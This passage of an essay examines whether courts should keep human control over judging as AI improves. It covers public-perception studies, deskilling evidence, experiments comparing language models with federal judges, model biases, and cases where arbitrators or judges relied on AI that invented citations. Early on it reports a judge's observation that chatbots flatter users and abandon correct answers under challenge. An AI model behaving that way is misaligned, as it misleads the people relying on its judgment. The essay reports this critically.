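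Vos summarises a more practical worry from another Australian chief justice, Andrew Bell, that chatbots flatter their users and change or withdraw a confident answer when someone challenges it. A judge who gave way to every objection would not be persuaded by any of them, because the quality of the objection would make no difference. But developers may well correct this fault, and the argument would then depend on understanding or consciousness again.

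Many litigants would accept less than this ideal. A defendant in a busy bail court may get a few minutes of a judge's attention, and a small business may wait a year to recover a debt. Vos notes that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention, and that people accept the results. He expects litigants to choose a ruling within minutes, at little or no cost, over a human decision that takes months or years. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for smaller construction disputes argued only in writing. The AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it.

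The reply is that a party may give up her own right to be heard, but nobody else may give it up for her. Vos accepts machine decisions where the parties have given free and fully informed consent, and he sees no reason in principle why commercial parties should not agree to them. But a tenant who has to choose between a ruling today and a hearing in two years is not choosing very freely. If consent is the test, a court system that neglects its waiting times could lead many parties to consent just to avoid the delay.

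Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked participants to rate the procedural fairness of human and AI judges in cases involving a consumer refund, a bail decision and a prison sentence. Human judges averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale and AI judges slightly below 4, according to Innovation Origins. An AI proceeding with a hearing and an understandable decision scored as well as a human proceeding with neither. On those ratings, being heard and understanding the decision can make up for the absence of a human judge.

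Four years later, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) added a third possibility, a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, people rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human judge, but adding the human reviewer eliminated the difference. The experiments also varied how much work the reviewer did, and even a brief review was enough (NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*). The difference disappeared among white and conservative participants but only shrank among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated AI decisions as less fair than human or hybrid ones, which received about the same ratings.

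These results are awkward for the view that courts owe people real attention, because participants wanted a human to be present but did not seem to mind whether that human was paying attention. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. A court might hurry its reviewers and receive no complaints, so public satisfaction is poor evidence that anyone's case was properly heard.

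Opinion surveys are more mixed. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 56% found automated risk scoring of people up for parole unacceptable and 42% found it acceptable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), which reports those figures, also describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng. That study found a general aversion to AI judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. This may be because minorities have less confidence in human judges. Respondents in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) rated AI's fairness 2.92 out of 5 on average. They were slightly more positive, at 3.29, about whether the benefits of using AI for legal advice outweigh the risks.

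The appeal of a quick answer also depends on people believing they will get one. Only 31% of respondents in an American poll thought AI would help state courts work faster and more efficiently, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*.

The right to a hearing supports human control over the decision. It also supports control over the use of AI, because a judge who reads only what a program has selected is not attending to the party. In *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026), Kralik holds that judges must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, assess credibility and write the essential parts of their decisions. The right to a hearing supports a strong presumption of human control, which the party herself may waive. Criminal courts should be the most reluctant to accept a waiver, because it is hard for a defendant in custody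 to consent freely.

### Judgment kept by practice

The Supreme Court of India fears that people who delegate their thinking will lose the capacity for it. That loss matters only if courts still need the capacity, which the judges assumed. Professionals have lost many skills without harm. Few lawyers can now find a precedent in a printed digest as quickly as their predecessors could, and nobody proposes banning legal databases to preserve that skill.

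A court's safeguards depend on the skill of judging. If the rules rely on a judge to catch a program's errors, she has to be able to work out the right answer without it. A judge who has lost that ability can still sign the decision and take the blame for it, but her review does little to catch errors. Someone must also decide cases unlike any the program has handled, and keep the court open when the program fails.

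The judges' own example of dependence is weak. In a footnote, they describe how a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons accepted a quotation from a statute that the firm's AI program had invented, and the supervising partners missed it. This is evidence that the lawyers were careless, but not that anyone had lost a skill.

Better evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But each doctor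 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the drop appeared within months, which suggests that long experience may not protect a skill.

Office work is closer to what judges do, but the evidence from it is weaker on the question of ability. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, and those more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The workers were describing their own effort, and someone who puts less effort into a routine task may still be able to put more into a hard one.

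Neither study applies neatly to judges. Spotting a growth on a screen takes seconds and depends on visual attention, while a judge may spend weeks on a contested case and has to defend the result in writing, which is a form of practice. Judges lose much of that practice if AI drafts their reasons, but little if it only transcribes hearings. A similar decline could go unnoticed for years in a court, because judges have no agreed count of correct decisions, whereas doctors can count adenomas.

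The argument from skill mainly supports control over use, and control over adoption when a court decides which tasks to give to AI. It doesn't support absolute control, since people can keep a skill without exercising it every time. A court could reserve one contested case in five for judges to decide without AI. Comparing the reasoning in those cases with that in the other four would also provide some of the missing evidence.

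There is least evidence about people who have not yet learned to judge. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes widespread concern about "cognitive surrender" among students, who may never develop skills in research, writing and critical thinking if AI does their assignments. Some of those students will become judges. Comparing their work before and after they began using AI would show no decline, because they would have had no skill to lose.

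## If AI applied the law more accurately than judges

If judges make more mistakes than AI would, human control leaves litigants with more wrong decisions. Researchers gave federal judges an invented case in which a driver injured his passenger in an accident. He owed her either $250,000 or $750,000 for pain and other non-economic harm, depending on which American state's law applied. In one set of versions, the researchers intended the law to lead to the lower figure, but 17 of 23 judges chose the higher one. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) reports that GPT-5, a model from the American company OpenAI, chose the lower figure all 50 times. Taken at face value, these results mean that leaving the decision to judges would usually have made the driver liable for $500,000 too much.

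### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

The accident case bears on an old dispute about judging. Formalists believe judges should apply legal rules whatever they think of the result. Realists believe judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy, and many of them think this improves the law.

Spamann and Klöhn tested 31 American federal judges in an experiment published in 2016. They adapted the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, whom an international tribunal convicted of aiding Bosnian Serb forces in crimes against Muslim civilians. The tribunal's appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The judges in the experiment received agreed facts, both sides' written arguments, the statute, the trial judgment and one precedent, and had an hour to decide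 whether to uphold the conviction.

Half of the judges received a precedent that did not require specific direction, so the conviction should stand, and the other half received one that did, so it should fall. Spamann and Klöhn also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's, while the precedent made no statistically significant difference. When Spamann and Klöhn repeated the experiment with 91 law students, the students followed the precedent and the defendant's character did not sway them.

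In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided the same appeal 100 times, 25 times in each of the four versions. The trial judgments and precedents were too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was the sympathetic Horvat, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Overall, the precedent influenced the model's decisions, but the defendant's character had no significant effect. Posner and Saran concluded that the model was a competent judge but resembled the students more than the professionals.

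That assessment is a little generous. By the researchers' own figures, GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent called for reversal. They suspect that the model tends to uphold convictions because most real appeals fail. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so these decisions were not strictly errors, but they did not strictly follow it either. When the researchers repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 produced a different outcome. A defendant would have good reason to object to a conviction that depended on when the court ran the program.

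Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it to consider sympathy, and in Horvat's case they asked it to take a realist approach. It gave moral and policy reasons for following the precedent and still upheld his conviction. The defendant's character affected its answers only when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. Oddly, changing the model's role worked where direct instructions had not, so a court that relied on such a model would need to control the wording of its requests closely.

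### A rule, a standard and a car accident

The accident case, which Klerman and Spamann designed and gave to 61 federal judges, is closer to most judges' daily work than a war crimes appeal. The passenger has suffered $750,000 of non-economic harm. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 at the time of the experiment, and Nebraska law has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both parties lived in the other. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

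Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, where a rule required them to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, where the standard was to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that state to be the one where both people lived when the accident happened. They also varied which of the two people deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This gave eight versions of the case.

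The judges reached the intended answer 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. Sympathy did not significantly affect their decisions. GPT-5 read the complete file and reached the intended answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. Posner and Saran gave the case to seven other models, most of which had also decided the war crimes appeal.

| Who decided | Intended answer in the accident case | Behaviour in the war crimes appeal |
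|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% | Closer to students |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% | Closer to students |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 90% | Closer to students |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% | Closer to students |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% | Not tested |
| Federal judges | 52% | The comparison group |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% | Closer to students |
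| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% | Closer to judges |

The companies had replaced all of these models by late 2026, so the results may well understate what current ones can do. But GPT-4.1 did much worse than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state every time, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming. Ten of the 13 judges who had the Wyoming rule applied it correctly. A Wyoming court that had handed these cases to GPT-4.1 would have got every one wrong, and without a human judge to dissent, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

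### What a prepared file leaves out

"Accuracy" in these experiments means agreement with an answer that the researchers fixed in advance. That is reasonable for the Wyoming cases, but Posner and Saran doubt that the standard in South Dakota had only one answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the passenger's medical treatment were all in Kansas, and Posner and Saran are not sure that a real South Dakota court would be wrong to do the same. If the South Dakota cases have no single correct answer, the fair comparison is in Wyoming, where 10 of 13 judges and all 100 runs of GPT-5 gave the expected answer. GPT-5 still did better, but 13 judges are too few to show by how much.

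The task also left out much of a judge's usual work. Nobody testified, and the judge didn't have to decide whom to believe, because another judge had supposedly made findings of fact before falling ill. The researchers supplied the statutes and precedents too, so the models didn't have to search for the law, the step where the Mumbai tribunal apparently went wrong. Posner and Saran found no invented authorities in GPT-5's opinions, but a model that is given the right cases has little reason to invent any.

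The experiments compared a model working under the conditions that suit it best with judges working under worse conditions than usual. The judges had 50 minutes, no clerks and no colleagues to consult. In the war crimes appeal, three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they entered, a slip that a clerk would probably catch.

Even in a fairer test, 200 runs of GPT-5 would be more like asking one judge the same questions repeatedly than like asking 200 judges. Human judges tend to misread a rule in different ways, and litigants can appeal to somebody who reads it differently. A single model used throughout a court system would repeat its misreading in every courtroom, and on appeal if the appeal court used it too.

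### The models' own biases

A model that ignores a defendant's remorse can still be biased. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models pairs of short cases that differed in one irrelevant detail. Two were versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5, called Instant and Thinking, and the others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1.

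In an employment discrimination claim, the models awarded about one and a half to three times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, while people awarded three times as much. In a capital case, an expert witness's university shifted the likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale for the models and by 1.5 points for people. DeepSeek gave a doctor about a year longer in prison than a receptionist for the same embezzlement, a larger gap than the eight months for people. The other models that answered showed only small differences. The models also rated a person's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale after someone had broken her iPad, while people rated it 0.5 points higher.

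These numbers are rough because Liu averaged only about ten answers for each version, and the human benchmarks come from other studies with different cases. The spread of the answers is more worrying than the averages. ChatGPT 5 Thinking's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $8 million to $35 million, and ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. The accident case called for a choice between two states, and the best models gave the same answer every time. Liu's cases mostly called for an amount that no rule determines. Irrelevant details may influence a model more in such cases, as they do people, and trial judges decide many questions of this kind, such as the length of a sentence or the damages for an injury.

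A user's phrasing can also change a model's answer. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests for this in court work by giving a model the same judgment twice, once with an instruction that hints at the answer the user prefers. Another test changes only a party's gender, nationality, region or social standing and checks whether the model's judgment changes. A court could run both tests on its own past cases before trusting a vendor's accuracy figures.

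### Whether accuracy should decide the matter

Hasday (2025) argues in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that accuracy is the most important goal of civil procedure, and that courts should give it up only where a slight gain would cost too much. If a machine were demonstrably more accurate, he says, most objections to it would lose their force. For example, people would care less about how it reached a decision if they were confident the decision was right.

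His model is the robot umpire in minor league baseball, a tracking system that judges whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even critics of the machine concede that it is more accurate. Hasday explains this consensus with a formula. Out of every 100 cases, let *A* be the number with an answer that every judge would accept after a full review, and *B* the number without one. Let *C* be the share of the *A* cases that humans get wrong, and *D* the share that the machine gets wrong. A consensus that the machine is more accurate can form if

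*A* × (*C* − *D*) > *B*.

The formula assumes that the machine does worse than a human in every disputed case. If 95 pitches in 100 are clear, and humans miscall 8% of those while the machine miscalls none, the machine makes 7.6 fewer errors on them. That is more than the five disputed pitches, so the machine does better overall even on this worst-case assumption.

Courts rarely meet this condition. Suppose judges are wrong in 48% of clear cases, as the accident experiment suggests if we accept all its intended answers, and the machine is never wrong. Even then, at least 68 cases in 100 would need an undisputed answer to meet the condition. But people tend not to litigate cases with an obvious answer, so Hasday thinks consensus will rarely, if ever, form about ordinary litigation. He sees more hope in asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications, where lawyers filter out fewer of the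 easy cases.

Where there is no consensus, he suggests comparing results. New York law requires judges to set bail based only on the risk that a defendant will not return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could reduce jailing there by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The algorithm was a statistical model, not a language model, and Hasday finds such comparisons hard to make in most areas of law, including bail. Still, India's draft ban on risk scoring would rule out such a tool however well it performed. If the estimate is even half right, such a ban could keep many people in jail unnecessarily.

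Baseball also shows that somebody has to define accuracy before a machine can achieve it. The written strike zone is three-dimensional, but players and fans expect umpires to call balls on some pitches that technically touch it. The league therefore programmed a two-dimensional zone, contrary to its own rule. Hasday sees this as evidence that programmers can build in whatever flexibility people want. It is equally evidence that whoever programs the machine may end up rewriting the rule, which would give a supplier a lot of power in a court.

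### Judges who depart from the law

Posner and Saran take seriously the idea that the judges who ignored the formal answer may have been judging well. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who bends a rule may prevent an absurd or cruel result. In the accident case, 69% of the judges chose the law without a cap, although that was the intended answer in only 54% of their cases. They may have thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. Supreme courts in 14 states have struck down such caps. Posner and Saran had already concluded in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judging rather than try to replicate it.

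They also argue that GPT-4o cannot have been the better judge in the war crimes appeal, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students judge better than professionals. This is less decisive than they suggest, because students might be better at applying a precedent to agreed facts and much worse at running a trial.

The judges' written opinions give the realist defence only modest support. Of the 26 judges who departed from the intended answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the driver and passenger lived in different states. They had counted the driver's move after the accident, although the test is where people lived at the time, so this looks like a mistake rather than mercy. In the war crimes appeal, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the judges may have been responding to nationality as well as remorse. None of the judges mentioned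 sympathy, so a losing party would have had nothing to challenge. Two judges in Wyoming did better when they refused to apply the Kansas cap, because they openly invoked a public policy exception that an appeal court could accept or reject.

### Paar's claim that AI cannot judge

Paar rejects the comparison altogether. In her view, judging requires social skills for finding facts, legal skills for assessing them and the ability to justify the result, and AI falls short in all three. She considers this a difference in kind that more data and computing power will not remove. In her example, residents of a small town claim that a chemical company caused cancer by polluting the groundwater. The judge has to manage distressed families, weigh conflicting scientific studies and explain the outcome to people who are not scientists. Paar argues that a program may produce the right text without understanding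 any of this.

Parts of this argument are out of date. She repeats a criticism that language models cannot state the grammatical rules of the languages they use, but current models do so when asked. She also writes that models tend to apply average solutions and struggle to treat each case as unique. However, GPT-5 correctly changed its answer whenever the forum or the place of the accident changed, and it explained why a Hawaiian precedent that the defendant relied on did not control the case. The best models already match or exceed the judges in the experiment at legal assessment from a complete file, so the claim that they cannot do this task is no longer credible.

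Her case is stronger on fact-finding. Current models can hold a spoken conversation, ask follow-up questions and compare an answer with a file, but the experiments by Posner and Saran didn't test whether they can tell an honest but confused witness from a liar as well as a judge can. Judges misread witnesses too, so the question is one of degree, and a fair test could show that models are better or worse at it.

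The remaining point is philosophical. Paar draws on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it, and holds that a program can only behave in accordance with rules. Even a perfect test score could not refute this, because it would show only that the program's behavior matched the rules. Since the claim is compatible with perfect accuracy, it also gives a litigant no reason to expect a wrong decision from a machine. It works better as a version of the argument from reasons, that courts owe people a justification somebody actually holds.

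### Where greater accuracy would change the case for control

Accuracy doesn't defeat the arguments from reasons, accountability or lawful authority, but it means that acting on them leads to more wrong decisions. The case against acting on them is strongest where a clear rule applies to undisputed facts and the file is complete, as in the Wyoming cases. If a tested model is right nearly every time and judges are wrong in one case out of four, a strong presumption in favour of a human decision begins to look hard to justify. The presumption could reasonably give way for small sums that a court can order someone to repay, if the law allowed it and a judge would hear any appeal. Posner and Saran imagine a similar arrangement for low-stakes disputes, modelled on how courts review government agencies' decisions.

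The presumption should hold where witnesses conflict, where the legal test is reasonableness or where the judge has to set a sentence. There is no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy in such cases, and Liu's results give some reason to expect bias and inconsistency from the models. The accuracy argument hasn't been refuted for these cases, but it lacks evidence.

A court that relied on a model's accuracy would also need more control over adoption and over the tool. If it had tested GPT-4o on the accident case and then accepted GPT-4.1 as an upgrade, accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 50%. The court would have to test every new version on the kind of case it hears before accepting it.

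Courts could also gain some of this accuracy while leaving the decision to judges. In one version of the baseball system, a human umpire calls every pitch and each team may challenge a limited number of calls, which the machine reviews. A court could let the losing party ask for a model's reading of the governing rule. The judge would still decide the case, but she would have to answer any disagreement with that reading in writing before her order took effect. Of the 17 judges who chose the higher figure for the driver, nine had relied on where he lived after the accident, and a challenge would have given them a chance to notice the mistake.

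## Where assistance ends and delegation begins

A judge who has to respond to a program's reading of the law still decides the case. If she adopts that reading every time because responding would take an afternoon, it becomes hard to say who decides. Delegation here means handing to someone or something else a judgment that the law assigns to the judge. Under an old legal rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone to whom the law entrusts a power may not pass it on without permission. The rule has never required judges to work alone, and courts had worked out much of what human helpers may do before judges began using chatbots.

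### Human assistants

Justice Martin Sheehan summarised the older Canadian law in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A decision-maker may use clerks, research assistants and translators, and may consult colleagues. Others may even help write the reasons, as long as the decision-maker stays responsible for them and no reader could conclude that someone else took control. Canadian courts also require the person who decides a case to have heard it, because a party who addresses one person and receives another's decision has not really had a hearing.

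A South African arbitration tested how far drafting help can go. In 1999 a trainee lawyer, Dario Milo, wrote the first draft of the award in a complex commercial dispute. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), Milo recalls that he followed the arbitrator's views and directions, and that the arbitrator then restructured the draft and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of Milo's role from the arbitrator's detailed bill and asked the courts to set the award aside.

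The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, and the judges held that this could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction, but that an assistant may in no circumstances "usurp the decision-making function". The deciding question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

The award probably survived partly because the arbitrator had formed his views before Milo wrote anything. Milo's draft put an existing decision into words. An assistant who drafts before knowing the arbitrator's views is proposing a decision, even if the finished pages look the same.

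### An award without a real authority

The case before Justice Sheehan concerned a Quebec care provider that claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for a period when its beds were available but empty. The authority refused to pay in 2021. The provider's association gave formal notice of the dispute in August 2024, although its agreement with the government allowed only 90 days. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. He cited an article and four decisions in support, none of which exist.

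An error of law is not enough to annul an arbitral award in Quebec, so Sheehan had to find a procedural fault. He reasoned that parties who pick an arbitrator, in this case from a list of ten, may expect that person to decide. The arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, so that the award expresses only his opinion. And he must write the reasons himself because, as Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed, people often discover that their first impression was wrong only while writing their reasons.

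Because every authority cited was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his decision-making power and given up reviewing the result. Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind.

Sheehan thought his conclusion inevitable, but it would not follow from the account Jeanniot has given. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he drafted the award from his own assessment of the case and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he delegated his research and the checking of it, but not the choice between the parties. The false citations prove that nobody verified the text, but they are weaker evidence about who made the decision.

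The health authority pointed to Federal Court rulings that upheld immigration decisions even though officers had used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information. Sheehan replied that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer, not the software, had made each decision.

His test for annulment depends on more than the inference about delegation. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the proceedings and how far it affected the award, so an award might survive if AI was used minimally or on a minor issue. Jeanniot had no other case or article to support his reasoning. Looking for real ones might have made him reconsider, or it might have confirmed his view, since Sheehan himself noted that the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement.

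### A judge who asked ChatGPT after deciding

Colombia's Constitutional Court had already considered the case of a judge who, on its reading, decided first and consulted AI afterwards. A mother wanted her autistic son's health insurer to exempt him from fees and pay for his transport to therapy. In January 2023 an appeal judge, Juan Manuel Padilla García, upheld a ruling in her favour, asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions about the case and copied the answers into his judgment. According to TweakTown's *Judge uses ChatGPT in Colombian court case*, one question was whether an autistic minor is exempt from paying for his therapies.

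In the Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the judges examined the order of Padilla's reasoning to determine whether he or ChatGPT had made the decision. Before he announced his questions to ChatGPT, he had stated his position, identified the constitutional rules and a precedent on the same facts, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. The judges held that ChatGPT had not replaced him and that his decision was valid. They also found that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility, although he had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data.

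This test can mislead because a judge does not necessarily think in the order the paragraphs appear. Padilla had written that the arguments for his decision would be "determined in line with the use of artificial intelligence", which suggests a larger role for AI than the Constitutional Court saw. Another judge could ask the program first and write up the result in the approved order. A dated note of the judge's provisional view would be better evidence. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the guidelines that followed in Colombia require a detailed record of AI use. If that record included times, it could show whether the judge's view or the program's answer came first.

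Jeanniot says that he too decided first and consulted AI afterwards, yet Padilla's judgment stood and his award did not. The results are easier to reconcile if we remove the AI's contribution from each. Padilla's judgment would still have rested on real rules and a real precedent, while Jeanniot's award would have had no precedent behind it.

### Suspicion without a finding

*FJL v TGO* (2026) was an appeal in the High Court of South Africa about two children's private school. All three judges upheld an acting judge's order, and Justices Wright and Mahosi declined to discuss AI. Justice Opperman, who wrote separately, listed a dozen faulty references in the acting judge's judgment, including real cases under wrong citations, quotations pieced together from different judgments and an invented case against Volkswagen. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for at least the invented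 case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself.

Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". An assistant may summarise, research, edit and support drafting, provided that the judge verifies the output. Her best-known example is Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal, who had ChatGPT summarise an area of law while he was writing a judgment. The phrase "verifier of last instance" covers a judge who does the reasoning but relies on a program for the final check that the sources are real, which is roughly what Jeanniot says he did.

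She quoted the Supreme Court of India's rule that a decision based on invented precedents is void, but did not apply it, and neither side had asked her to. Instead, she applied the real law to the facts afresh and reached the same order.

American courts have yet to decide such a case. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam games store. He asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reports that, by LaPaglia's account, the arbitrator had said he used AI to write articles and wanted to finish quickly before a trip to the Galapagos Islands. Sarah Reynolds notes in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that the 29-page award arrived 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas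 holidays. None of this is strong evidence that ChatGPT decided the dispute, because a diligent arbitrator could write 29 pages in that time.

The court dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) without examining the allegations. It lacked jurisdiction because the case raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute was below $75,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. No appeal seems to have followed.

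Invented authorities exposed Jeanniot's reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such glaring errors, and the question becomes more pressing as models improve. A judge who handed every decision to an accurate program would produce judgments with no false citations, so the absence of false citations is no evidence that the judge decided the case.

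### When a score is already the decision

European Union law offers a way to test whether the person who signed a decision actually made it. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, which then refused to explain in detail how it had calculated the applicant's score. SCHUFA maintained that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

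The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The referring German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision, because the applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had reached its figure.

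A rule that forbids only decisions made "solely" by AI, such as the ban in India's draft regulations, could be read literally to let a court comply by having a judge click "approve" on each AI recommendation. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the recommendation could still be an automated decision if the judge relied on it heavily enough.

The ruling concerned lending rather than courts, and it set no threshold for how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a judge has delegated the decision, since a judge who thinks hard about every case may still agree with an accurate program 95 times in 100. A more informative test compares how often judges depart from the program with how often it is known to be wrong. If tests show that a program is wrong in ten cases out of 100 and judges depart from it in two, the judges are accepting at least eight wrong recommendations.

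### Drafting programs in Los Angeles

A judge who receives a finished draft is in much the same position as the lender who receives a score. Los Angeles judges are trying out Learned Hand, the program that alarmed Kralik. He puts the cost to the court at $300,000. After a judge uploads the documents in a case, the program identifies the issues and disputed facts, organises the arguments, and writes what the company calls a first draft of a tentative ruling or order. In California, a tentative ruling is a provisional decision that judges often publish before a hearing so that the parties can argue against it. The program also handles requests for summary judgment, which can end a case without a trial.

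The court requires judges to review and edit the drafts, and its presiding judge has promised that the program will not compromise their independence. The company's chief executive compares the program to a law clerk for judges who can't afford one. Kralik rejects the comparison. As a judge, he could train a research attorney in his own approach and ignore or reassign one whose work was poor. He threw some of their work away because he "didn't need a third bad brief" to help him with the other two. His last research attorney knew his views and worked from them, whereas Learned Hand's makers hope it will help deliver the same justice in every court. Kralik fears that one misreading of a case could then spread to all of those courts.

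Part of this objection is weak, because a judge can discard a generated draft at least as easily as a clerk's, without worrying about the clerk's feelings. The timing is more concerning, because Milo's draft came after the arbitrator had formed views, while a draft from Learned Hand can reach a judge before she has any. Nathan Hochman, the district attorney, fears that such a draft could predispose a judge to its result, and an anonymous judge worried that it would be a psychological anchor to overcome. Courts have long tolerated the same risk from clerks who recommend a result before the judge has read the file.

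The hearing is a partial safeguard because the losing side can challenge the tentative ruling, and a judge who has read the papers may well change her mind. But a judge who knows the case only through the draft has little basis for recognising a good objection to it.

Kralik wants courts to stop paying for such programs, to tell the parties when a judge has used one, and to use only those that litigants can examine. He also thinks no judge should have to use one. This last demand matters most for delegation. If a court sets caseloads assuming that every judge uses the program, a judge who distrusts a draft may not have time to write her own.

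### What the parties can agree to

An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so they can agree to an unusual arbitrator. One example is the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, introduced in November 2025, which drafts awards for a human to review. Before the AI drafts anything, the parties check its summary of their submissions, as Milo describes. This is a good safeguard that courts could copy, because the parties know the case better than anyone and each has a strong interest in noticing what the summary left out.

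Fortuna Arbitration, an American company, offers arbitration without a human arbitrator. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe its product, Arbitrus.ai, in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, and say it cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no hallucinations and only two ungrounded sources. However, two of the three run the company, and hypothetical disputes are usually tidier than real ones. Other arbitration providers are limiting the use of AI. ADR Services, with which Kralik is affiliated, forbids its arbitrators to leave factual findings, legal conclusions, judgments about credibility or the drafting of awards to AI.

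The parties' consent determines who decides. If both parties knowingly appoint a program, no arbitrator has delegated anything to it. Jeanniot's case was different because the parties had chosen him and, in Sheehan's view, received something else. If the parties appoint a person and agree that he may use AI, they have consented to his being assisted, and he still has to decide.

Even in arbitration, agreement has limits. Mayer Brown point out that French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so a fully automated award would be open to challenge there whatever the contract said. The parties also need to know what they are agreeing to. Gandall and colleagues expect automated arbitration to grow as more commerce, employment and speech move to private platforms, but people rarely negotiate these platforms' terms and often don't read them.

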